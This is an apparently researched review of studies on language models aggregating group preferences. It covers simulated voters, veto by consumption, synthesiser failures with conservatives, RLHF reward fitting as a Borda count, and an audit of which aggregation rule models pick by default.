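Most scores so far are low enough that the methods are hard to tell apart. Chooi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two one-sided populations. They searched each persona's stated ideology for keywords and found 431 progressives and 255 conservatives, with 129 adults in neither group. The conservative keywords included "libertarian" and "small government" as well as "family values", so the conservatives probably don't all agree about abortion.

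| Voters and method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative voters** | | | | | | |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Topic only | 0.2775 | 0.0263 | 0.0050 | 0.0225 | 0.0843 | 0.0220 |
| Statements | 0.2313 | 0.0263 | 0.0178 | 0.0393 | 0.0230 | 0.0305 |
| Statements and rankings | 0.1980 | 0.0295 | 0.0120 | 0.0215 | 0.0280 | 0.0048 |
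| Personas | 0.1065 | 0.0088 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0065 | 0.0010 |
| Random new statement | 0.1360 | 0.1013 | 0.0418 | 0.0640 | 0.0153 | 0.0135 |
| **Progressive voters** | | | | | | |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0000 | 0.0018 | 0.0000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Topic only | 0.0185 | 0.0280 | 0.0113 | 0.0048 | 0.0035 | 0.0215 |
| Statements | 0.0095 | 0.0103 | 0.0058 | 0.0135 | 0.0108 | 0.0200 |
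| Statements and rankings | 0.0055 | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0093 |
| Personas | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0143 |
| Random new statement | 0.2205 | 0.0130 | 0.0220 | 0.0532 | 0.0388 | 0.0120 |

On abortion, the synthesiser with statements scored 0.2313 among conservatives and 0.0095 among progressives. A score of 0.23 can arise when 60 of the 100 voters all prefer the same 63 statements to the new one. The conservative score is far above the 0.01 that a new statement can lose through the scoring method. None of the 40 statements the synthesiser wrote for conservatives was in the core, compared with 24 of the 40 it wrote for progressives. Even with the rankings, only one of the 40 statements for conservatives was in the core. Veto by consumption chose a core statement in 36 of 40 elections.

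Chooi and colleagues report that the synthesisers sometimes did worse with conservatives than a random pick. However, the published figures for a random original statement are identical for the two groups on every topic, including the 99th percentiles. Two groups with different voters and statements would not produce the same numbers, so either the researchers pooled the groups or the tables contain a copying error. The figures for a random new statement do differ between the groups, and they support the same conclusion. Among conservatives, the synthesiser with statements did worse than a random new statement on abortion, the environment and trust in elections, and better on the other three topics.

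Personas helped the most. With them, the synthesiser's score among conservatives fell to 0.1065 on abortion, and the synthesiser beat a random new statement on all six topics. Perhaps the statements alone didn't reveal who the voters were. Their writers were told to build bridges and not to mention their own identity, so 20 statements by conservatives may look much like 20 statements by anybody, whereas the personas give the voters' political views. However, the model that simulated the votes had also read the personas, so the synthesiser had the same information that produced the votes. Seven facts about a real person would probably reveal less about how she votes.

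Even with personas, the synthesiser did much worse than veto by consumption. Chooi and colleagues describe the remaining gap as tenfold, but on abortion it is more than eightyfold. Veto by consumption did well with both groups because it uses only the rankings and needs no description of the group. The researchers give no results in these populations for the other four voting rules or for the selectors. Those four rules also use only rankings, so they have no built-in reason to do worse with conservatives.

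### Does post-training explain the failure?

In a stage called post-training, developers train a language model further so that its answers suit the general public. Chooi and colleagues expected that a model trained this way would struggle with any population that leans strongly to one side.

The results for progressives don't fit this well. That population is also one-sided, but the synthesiser with statements did better with it than with the mixed population on four of the six topics. On abortion, the result depended on which side the voters were on rather than on how one-sided they were.

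This is clearest with the topic-only synthesiser. Its instructions were the same for both groups, so any systematic difference in its scores must come from how well the model's default statement suits each group. The default suited progressives much better on abortion, the environment and policing. The two groups' scores were almost equal on the Electoral College and trust in elections, and conservatives had the better score on healthcare (0.0050 against 0.0113).

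The experiment can't show whether post-training causes this difference, because the researchers didn't compare a model before and after post-training. The model could also have picked up its default position from its pretraining text. The simulated conservatives may also be caricatures. If the model exaggerates their views on abortion when it plays them, they will reject statements that many real conservatives would accept. Veto by consumption would still score well, because it would find common ground among the caricatures.

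The instructions to find a middle ground between diverse perspectives may also have contributed, because a compromise between the two sides of the national abortion debate fits them even if it isn't what a group of conservatives has in common. But the same instructions did little harm among progressives, so they can explain the failure only if the model places the middle closer to the progressive side. An easy test would be to tell the synthesiser to write for this particular group instead of for diverse perspectives.

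### Other comparisons of voting and writing

These results date from early 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The selectors' main weakness was making poor use of a table of rankings, and a stronger model might do better. It is less clear that its default would also suit conservatives better.

*Habermolt* comes closest to an independent comparison. It tests a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. The agents write candidate statements and rank them all, and Schulze's rule picks the winner. The platform's developers compared the winners of ten deliberations with statements from nine other methods. Their baseline was a single call to a language model, which read all the opinions and wrote the position that the majority would endorse.

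Two other language models acted as judges. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or the baseline's represented that user better. The judge did this twice, swapping the order of the statements, and the comparison counted only if both answers agreed. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something that reads like legislation.

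| Method | Wins against the baseline (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze chooses | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank, Bradley-Terry chooses | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank, Bradley-Terry chooses | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
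| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Schulze's winner beat the synthesiser's single call according to both judges, but voting doesn't seem to be the main reason. Replacing Schulze's rule with a Bradley-Terry score calculated from the same rankings made little difference. When a single model wrote the candidates and the agents only ranked them, the winner lost to the baseline. The advantage therefore probably comes from the agents' own statements, which they had also written and ranked over several weeks instead of in a single round.

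*Habermolt* concludes that there is a trade-off between representativeness and actionability, and that agents don't recognise the most specific statement as their own. Only the GPT judge's results support the second claim. According to the Claude judge, the most specific statement beat the baseline 87% of the time, almost as often as Schulze's winner. The judges disagree too much for ten deliberations to show how well a method represents people, and no people rated the statements. The win rate is also pooled over all the agents, so a method can have a high win rate even if a minority strongly objects to every statement it produces.

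Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, compare a different kind of hybrid with the Habermas Machine. Their method applies social choice while generating the statement, and they report that it improves the statement's fit for the worst-off agent. That result doesn't show how the method would score on critical epsilon, which is a different standard.

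*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected free-form answers to ten questions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 per question, and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Summarising is a different task from finding common ground, because a summary should report disagreement that a statement of common ground may leave out. But a model that works from written opinions still has to identify the minority's view before it can write something the minority will accept.

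## How well do simulated voters stand in for people?

All the voters in the experiment by Chooi and colleagues are invented, so nobody can check their ballots against real ones. The results apply to people only if the model's rankings contain roughly the same mix of agreement and disagreement as a real population's. Parts of the design give reason to doubt that they do, and several studies that compared simulated answers with real ones help show how serious the problem is.

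### Three choices that could have tilted the results

GPT models wrote the statements, ranked them on the voters' behalf, and acted as selectors and synthesisers. This probably overstates how well the language-model aggregators perform. One selector nearly matched veto by consumption on abortion after reading only the 100 statements. It may have predicted what a mixed public would accept, or its choices may have matched the preferences of voters simulated by the same kind of model. Simulating the voters with another company's model would help distinguish these explanations. The problem affects the comparison among the voting rules less, because they all use the same ballots.

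The instruction to write "bridging" statements probably narrowed the gaps between methods. When most statements are conciliatory, even a random pick does well, and a synthesiser can't improve on them much. With blunter statements, every method could do worse, and veto by consumption's lead over Schulze would probably grow. Chooi and colleagues tried three other ways of generating statements, but these don't test this because those prompts also ask for bridging statements.

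The keyword search counted libertarians as conservatives, which should divide the conservative group on abortion and make it harder for a large coalition to block a statement. The synthesisers' poor scores among conservatives might therefore have been even worse in a group of social conservatives. The sorting is also crude because a persona described as fiscally conservative and socially liberal matches both keyword lists, yet the published counts put each persona in at most one group.

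### When a ranking only repeats the list

When the model had to rank 100 statements at once, it often returned them in a default order. Chooi and colleagues call such rankings "degenerate" and report that even the most capable models available frequently produced them.

Degenerate rankings can be mistaken for agreement. If all the voters see the statements in the same order, they submit nearly the same ballot, and every voting rule elects the statement at one end of the list, which has a critical epsilon close to 0. If each voter sees a different order, the ballots are effectively random, so large coalitions rarely form and most statements look acceptable.

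The researchers tested both scoring and the repeated choice of the ten best and ten worst statements at several reasoning settings.

| Method | Reasoning setting | Different rankings from 100 voters | Correlation with presentation order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Minimal | 99 | −0.13 |
| Scoring | Low | 100 | −0.99 |
| Scoring | Medium | 98 | −0.95 |
| Repeated choice | Minimal | 79 | 0.03 |
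| Repeated choice | Low | 98 | 0.04 |
| Repeated choice | Medium | 100 | 0.03 |

Counting different rankings is a weak test, because scoring at the low setting gave 100 different rankings even though almost all of them must have been close to the reverse of the list. More reasoning made scoring worse, although *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models that reason at length are almost unaffected by the order of information. That study used multiple-choice and multi-document tasks, and reasoning may help less when there are 100 similar opinions and no correct answer.

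The experiment used repeated choice at the low setting, with five rounds for 100 statements. The researchers instructed the model in the prompt not to copy the order of the list, and they repeated any query that returned an invalid answer, such as one containing a made-up statement code.

A correlation near zero doesn't rule out every effect of position, because a model that favoured statements at both ends of the list over those in the middle would also score about zero. Random rankings would pass both tests and reproduce one of the experiment's results. With random ballots, a statement is almost never blocked unless two or more of the 100 voters rank it last, so about 73% of statements would be in the proportional veto core. In the experiment, the share was 71% to 74% on five topics and 58% on abortion.

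The ballots were not random, since they resembled the rankings that the model produced at the medium setting, and the worst statements were much worse than chance would produce. With random ballots, the 99th percentile of critical epsilon would be about 0.03, but on those five topics it was between 0.08 and 0.18. Still, a typical statement on these topics was about as safe from a veto as it would have been among voters with no shared views. Abortion is the only topic on which simulated groups clearly blocked more statements than such voters would, so most of the evidence about conflict between groups comes from that topic.

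### Simulated ballots beside human ones

Other researchers have simulated voters whose real choices they knew. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used data from 180 university students in Zurich who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both now old models. In some versions, each simulated voter received a persona based on one student's survey answers about districts, types of project and costs.

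On these ballots, everyone chose five projects. The researchers compared each student with the matching simulated voter by dividing the number of projects both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Random ballots would score about 0.13. Personas raised LLaMA-2's score from 0.14 to 0.21 and GPT-4's from 0.18 to 0.30. At 0.30, GPT-4 typically matched a little over two of a student's five choices.

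The collective rankings were closer. Yang and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of projects, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. GPT-4's collective ranking scored 0.54 with personas and 0.39 without, while LLaMA-2's scored 0.12 and −0.04. Errors in individual ballots can partly cancel out, so a simulation may predict what a group wants better than what each member wants.

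The study also found that reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that its tau with the original was −0.2. Each simulated voter still gave a convincing reason for its choices, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up.

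*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) reports a larger comparison with six language models. The journal version (2026) covers 363 simulated elections. Some used survey data from US national elections, and others used a survey and a real vote from a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents decided which local projects to fund. The models received each person's demographic details and political interests, and in Aarau also the kinds of project the person favoured.

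| Vote | Options | People simulated | Match with individual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections, 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | about 17,000 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey on hypothetical projects | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% |

The match is based on pairs of options, and appears to be the share of a person's preferences between them that the simulated ballot reproduced. If so, the results for Aarau are no better than chance. A ballot that picked three of the 33 projects at random would reproduce about 8.5% of the preferences, and one that picked two of the five at random would reproduce 30%. The US result is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the profiles included whether a person was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, which makes a two-way choice fairly easy to predict. Ranking 100 statements is much more like the Aarau vote than the US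 one.

The simulated voters' choices also depended more on the ballot format than people's did. People's choices were 97.1% consistent across formats, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the language models.

### Why proportional rules looked more robust

Majumdar and colleagues then compared the projects that won with simulated ballots to those that won with human ballots. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can only pay for projects that the voter supports. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, the two sets of winners matched by 69.9% on average, which was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. Part of the advantage comes from equal shares funding many more projects, but a lead of 22.8% remained when the researchers compared equal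 numbers of winners.

Their explanation is that cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of the voters abstained. This stability is useful if some ballots are missing or wrong, but it weakens the case that the models represented anyone, because the winners can match even when the simulated ballots are inaccurate. If the individual ballots were no better than chance, much of the agreement on winners must come from the projects' costs and general popularity.

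The finding also doesn't transfer directly to common-ground statements. A budget vote can fund several cheap projects, but a group that wants a single statement has to choose one. The study also did not test veto by consumption, which protects minorities in proportion to their size, but only if their preferences appear on the ballots.

A more modest use of simulation is to fill in for people who probably won't vote. Majumdar and colleagues identified likely abstainers, such as people with little political engagement, and simulated only their ballots. This recovered some of the winners lost through low turnout, and worked better than simulating the ballots of randomly chosen voters. The other ballots still come from people, which limits the damage from bad predictions.

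How well a model stands in for a person seems to depend heavily on the information it has about them. Removing the kinds of project a person favoured from the profile reduced the match by 18.1%, the largest drop, while removing political interests reduced it by only 3.5%. Chooi and colleagues' personas include no stated opinion on the topic of the vote. The Habermas Machine has an advantage here because its reward model takes each member's own opinion as input and was trained on real rankings.

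### Too much agreement within groups

Predictions can be accurate for individuals and still misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of a group prefers X and 40% prefers Y, and nothing in the profiles shows who prefers which. Predicting X for everyone is most accurate, but it makes the group look unanimous. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) finds that when a model answered opinion polls for one respondent at a time, it tended to give the most probable answer, often with little or no variation. Asking the model directly how a group's answers were distributed generally worked better, but a distribution doesn't provide the individual rankings that a voting rule needs.

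*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a method that asks a language model several times for each simulated voter's choice and keeps the most frequent answer. This makes each vote less erratic, but it probably also makes the group more uniform.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared Korean personas with a survey of real people. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents. Levels of support within demographic groups also differed between the personas and the survey by 29 percentage points on average.

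Simulations seem especially prone to exaggerating the role of politics. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated Americans. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also finds that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans is too wide. The spread of answers within each party was 41% to 91% of the human level, depending on the model and the survey. Adjusting the answers to match each party's real averages corrected the gap between the parties, but answers to different questions were still correlated in unrealistic ways.

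Some studies find that models exaggerate differences between groups, but *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that a model often gives very similar answers when it plays groups that disagree in reality. A model can make both errors if it relies heavily on political labels and little on other characteristics. A simulated population would then exaggerate the conflict between left and right and miss, say, a disagreement between tenants and homeowners.

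These errors matter for the proportional veto core because a coalition's power depends on how many people agree. In the earlier example, the critical epsilon was 0.23 because 60 of 100 voters all preferred the same 63 statements to the chosen one. If only 40 of those 60 would really have agreed, and no other coalition gave a higher value, it would be 0.40 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.03. The synthesiser's average score of 0.2313 among conservatives on abortion could therefore be much too high, even if the model is right about what most conservatives think.

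More detailed personas or a newer model might help, but neither is guaranteed to. Chooi and colleagues' personas are much more detailed than a list of demographic facts, but nobody has compared their spread of opinion with that of real people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) finds that general-purpose post-training makes simulated groups more uniform. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that personas work best when people largely agree, which would make them least reliable on divisive questions, where common ground is hardest to find.

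### Which findings need a human trial?

Veto by consumption is guaranteed to pick a core statement from any set of complete ballots, whether they come from simulated voters or people. Among the other voting rules, Borda did best and plurality worst both with simulated voters and on four sets of human ballots, so their order probably carries over to people. Plurality did no better than a random pick with simulated voters, but that result does not carry over, because plurality beat a random pick on the human ballots.

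Veto by consumption succeeded with only 20 simulated voters and 20 statements. It could plausibly do the same with people, but this is less certain because real opinions may be more varied than simulated ones, and small samples could miss more of them. Researchers could test this without recruiting anyone by drawing small samples from large existing collections of human ballots.

The selectors' poor use of rankings probably doesn't depend on who cast the votes, because a table of human rankings would be just as hard for the model to read. The comparison between synthesisers and voting rules is much more likely to depend on it. In the mixed population, the differences are mostly below 0.01, and a preference shared by the synthesiser and the simulated voters could easily account for them.

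The synthesisers' failure with conservatives is the result that most needs testing with people. Researchers could recruit real conservatives and progressives, collect their opinions on abortion, and have each group rank about 20 statements by its own members alongside a synthesiser's statement, without telling them who wrote each one. If the synthesiser's statement had a critical epsilon near 0.23 among the conservatives, the failure would be real. A value near 0.03 would suggest that the simulated conservatives were mostly caricatures.

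## Which preferences are already built into a trained language model?

Other people's preferences shape a language model before it writes a group's common ground. Before releasing a chatbot, developers typically show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit one reward model to everybody's choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training. Fitting the reward model aggregates many people's choices into a single set of scores, so it can be compared with a voting rule.

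### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

The Habermas Machine's reward model reads a member's opinion and predicts that member's ranking. The reward model in standard RLHF doesn't know who made which choice. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, in which

probability that people prefer *x* to *y* = e^r(*x*) / (e^r(*x*) + e^r(*y*)),

where r(*x*) is the reward of answer *x*. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

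Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The best-fitting rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against the others equals its average win rate in the data. If the prediction were too low, a higher reward would fit better. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so the rewards must follow the order of the win rates in the data. A Borda score is the same win rate in different units, since a ballot gives a statement one point for each statement ranked below it.

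In the earlier example, sixty people rank A over C over B and forty rank B over C over A. If they compare the three statements in pairs, A beats both B and C by sixty votes to forty, and C beats B by the same margin.

| Statement | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Borda points | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 120 | 0.27 |
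| C | 40% | 60% | – | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% | 80 | −0.27 |

A gets the highest reward, so training pushes the chatbot towards the statement that forty people like least. The fitted model treats their choices as random variation around a single shared preference. It predicts that A beats B 63% of the time and beats C 57% of the time, though both figures are 60% in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters, like voters under Borda, may have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the forty claimed to prefer C to B, C's average win rate would rise to 70%. C would then get the highest reward instead of A, and the forty prefer C to A.

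### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 1 to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −0.1 to each of the others, its average value is 0.12 per user. But 80% of users prefer answers without it, so a chatbot trained on their comparisons learns to leave it out.

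Pooling orders answers by their average value under certain conditions. The main condition is that each person's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. This may be reasonable for small differences in taste, but it is a poor description of a divisive topic, where somebody who dislikes one statement in favour of abortion rights will probably dislike the next one too.

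A better way of fitting rewards can't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can correctly rank options by their average value for every population from comparisons alone. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that for any RLHF method, there is a population whose average rewards are arbitrarily far from those the method produces.

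Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average welfare can be lost. Their measure, distortion, is the average value the best possible model would provide divided by the average value the trained model provides, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that a population could get half the average value that was achievable.

The analysis assumes that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and that developers collect unlimited comparisons. Each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, in which β (beta) sets how reliably they choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

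| Method | Distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee possible with one comparison per person | (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) | 2.5 |
| Nash learning | the same | 2.5 |
| Standard RLHF, free to move any distance from the starting model | above that value, at most its square | between 2.5 and 6.4 |
| Standard RLHF, kept close to the starting model | can grow exponentially with β | no upper limit given |

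An example shows the loss that no method can avoid. Suppose ten people out of a hundred value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining ninety value *a* at 0 and each of the others at 0.044. At β = 5, the ten almost always choose *a*, and the ninety choose it 44.5% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. Every answer, including *a*, then wins half of its comparisons overall, so no method can tell from these comparisons that *a* is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other answer.

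Standard RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point, as they usually do. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer *c* that the starting model almost never writes. The rewards of two other answers, *a* and *b*, then mostly reflect how often each beats *c*. The limit keeps the chatbot from learning to write *c* often, so training favors whichever of *a* and *b* has the higher reward, even though people may value it far less than the other. This example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

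Nash learning avoids the problem because it doesn't assign rewards. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the chatbot is allowed to produce. Its guarantee for average welfare is better, and holds whichever pairs people compare and however tight the limit is, but it doesn't help the forty. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so a chatbot trained this way would also write A every time if it were free to choose any answer.

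### Can training overrule everybody?

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward fitting against two axioms, which are basic requirements for a voting rule. Pareto optimality requires *x* to rank above *y* if everyone prefers *x* to *y*. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority preferences between pairs whenever those preferences form a complete ranking that the reward model can produce.

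They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad class of similar methods that use convex loss functions can violate both, even when given everyone's complete ranking. The proof assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of an answer, and that each person's ranking also fits such a sum.

Training can produce a reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference between two slightly different versions of a statement. The model scores every statement with the same weights, and the weights that best fit people's preferences between very different statements may put the version nobody prefers slightly ahead. This error barely worsens the fit because the two scores are nearly equal.

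A reward model that could score every answer freely would not make this mistake, because Borda respects unanimous preferences, but it could still violate majority consistency. Real reward models are probably somewhere in between, since training can often adjust their features as well as their weights. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

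They also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each answer by the number of others it beats head to head, and gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that the reward model can rank first. It fills the remaining places in the same way, without contradicting a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley-Terry fitting, on synthetic and real preference data.

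These repairs have a limitation for finding common ground. Ge and colleagues prove that their rule always ranks an answer first if a majority of people do, so in the example it again puts A first. The axioms check whether training follows unanimous and majority preferences, not whether it protects a minority.

### The number of similar answers matters too

The reward model also depends on which answers people compare. Adding a rewording of C to the example changes the Borda winner from A to C, so C would also get the highest reward.

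Procaccia and colleagues show that standard reward fitting is sensitive even to near-duplicates. They propose a weighted version that reduces the influence of near-duplicates and prove that it is robust to them. In their experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

All three of these researchers also worked on the proportional veto core experiments, where the number of similar statements counts as useful information. The two positions are compatible because the core relies on a distribution that voters broadly accept, whereas the mix of answers in a training set may only reflect what a model tends to produce.

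### Should developers choose the voting rule deliberately?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory can help decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how developers combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats choosing fair principles for combining different values as part of the alignment problem.

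Conitzer and colleagues propose, among other things, having several people rank the answers to the same prompt, combining their rankings with a voting rule, and training the reward model on the combined ranking. Peters uses his emoji example to criticize this proposal, because the same majority would still win on every prompt. His proportional alternative needs data showing which choices came from the same rater, and he doesn't know whether the result would stay proportional through the later stages of training. An experiment by Peters and colleagues on moral judgements about self-driving cars gives some early evidence that pooling makes a difference. A single model trained on everyone's answers made more majoritarian decisions than proportional voting among models of individual people.

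A more basic objection is that RLHF isn't an election. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Dai and Fleisig make this case in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024). Elections have separate candidates, whereas a chatbot's possible answers form a vast, structured space, and the chatbot changes while developers are still collecting comparisons. Theorems about a fixed list of candidates therefore apply less directly to RLHF, but someone still has to decide between people who disagree.

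The best defence of standard training is probably that many comparisons are about quality rather than values. If raters are all trying to identify the correct or clearer answer, their disagreements are mostly errors, and it is sensible to average them out. This would help explain how a method with poor worst-case guarantees can still produce useful chatbots. Ge and colleagues accept this reasoning where there is a common truth to estimate, but not where people have different values. Raters in published datasets do disagree a good deal, though. Peters quotes a survey that found 63% to 77% agreement among raters, or between raters and researchers, but such figures don't separate errors from differences in values.

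Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling comparisons based on two conflicting standards can make a reward model more likely to score a harmful answer higher. In half of the comparisons in their dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for one trained on all the data.

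Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Choosing answers by the low end of that range reduced the figure to 13.4%, but accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

In the example, an accurate model of this kind would give C a narrow range of scores and A a wide one, because sixty people love A and forty don't. Choosing by the bottom of the range would then favour C. But Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, which comes close to letting the least satisfied person in a hundred decide. They didn't test the method on political statements.

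### Does post-training explain the failure with conservatives?

The Borda result suggests that if pooled comparisons shape what a model writes by default, that default should suit only groups who agree with most of the raters. This fits the simulations better than Chooi and colleagues' suspicion that post-training leaves a model ill-suited to any one-sided group, since the synthesisers struggled with conservatives but not with progressives. Even with a perfectly representative sample of raters, the chatbot would learn to write A if 60% of them preferred it.

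The statements the GPT model wrote from the topic alone fit this prediction on only some topics. On abortion, none of the 40 statements was in the core for simulated conservatives, compared with 20 of 40 for simulated progressives. On the environment the figures were 4 and 29, but on healthcare they were 30 and 24.

Pooled comparisons could also help explain why the summaries tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tended to under-represent minority positions, but other parts of training, including the pretraining text, could produce the same tendency. Developers also write guidelines. In Constitutional AI, a method that Conitzer and colleagues discuss, a model gives feedback in place of people based on written principles, so whoever writes those principles influences the result without comparing any answers.

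The main evidence pointing to post-training in particular is that base models are more politically moderate than post-trained ones. Chooi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Rozado for this. But a model can be moderate overall and still lean one way on abortion, and the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

A direct test would train three chatbots from the same base model, differing only in whether conservatives, progressives, or equal numbers of both compared the answers used in training. Each chatbot would write statements on abortion given only the topic. The base model would do the same, with a few examples in its prompt to show the task. Conservatives and progressives would then rank these statements alongside statements from their own group. The base model may write badly, so the researchers should compare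 how the two groups ranked the same statement.

If the base model's statements already did worse with conservatives, pretraining would be at least partly responsible. If the gap appeared only after training on comparisons, and reversed when conservatives were the raters, the raters' pooled preferences would be the likely cause. If it appeared in all three chatbots regardless of the raters, a more probable cause would be something else they shared, such as the guidelines or the example answers used in training. Repeating the training with the same raters but with Nash learning or a range of scores would show whether changing the aggregation method helps or whether the choice of raters matters more.

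## What does a language model do with disagreement when it is given no rule?

Training can give a language model a default position on a topic, and it may also give the model a default way of weighing one person's wishes against another's. People who ask a model to combine their views rarely specify a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, an August 2026 audit by Yuxuan Du, measures what three recent models do when they are given no rule. In one task, two people rate five options from 0 to 10 and want a joint recommendation.

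| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C wins by the utilitarian standard because it has the highest total rating, and D wins by the Rawlsian standard because its lower rating is higher than any other option's. Both standards appear in the Habermas Machine's forerunner. The results differ because C is excellent for the second person but poor for the first, while D is mediocre for both. Somebody has to choose a rule, because the ratings alone don't determine which is the better joint choice.

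### Picking a rule without mentioning it

Du generated 1,000 sets of ratings at random and built another 1,000 from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, by pairing users who had rated the same films. The two rules chose different options in 600 of each 1,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered every task under three sets of instructions. The first only asked for a joint recommendation. The second left control of the rule to the user, telling the model to ask before recommending anything if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

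The table covers the tasks on which the rules select different options. The last four rows show how often the model recommended the option with the highest total. Nearly all its other recommendations matched the Rawlsian rule.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one option, no instruction about the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommends one option, user keeps control | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
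| Recommends one option, user delegates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest total, random ratings, no instruction | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
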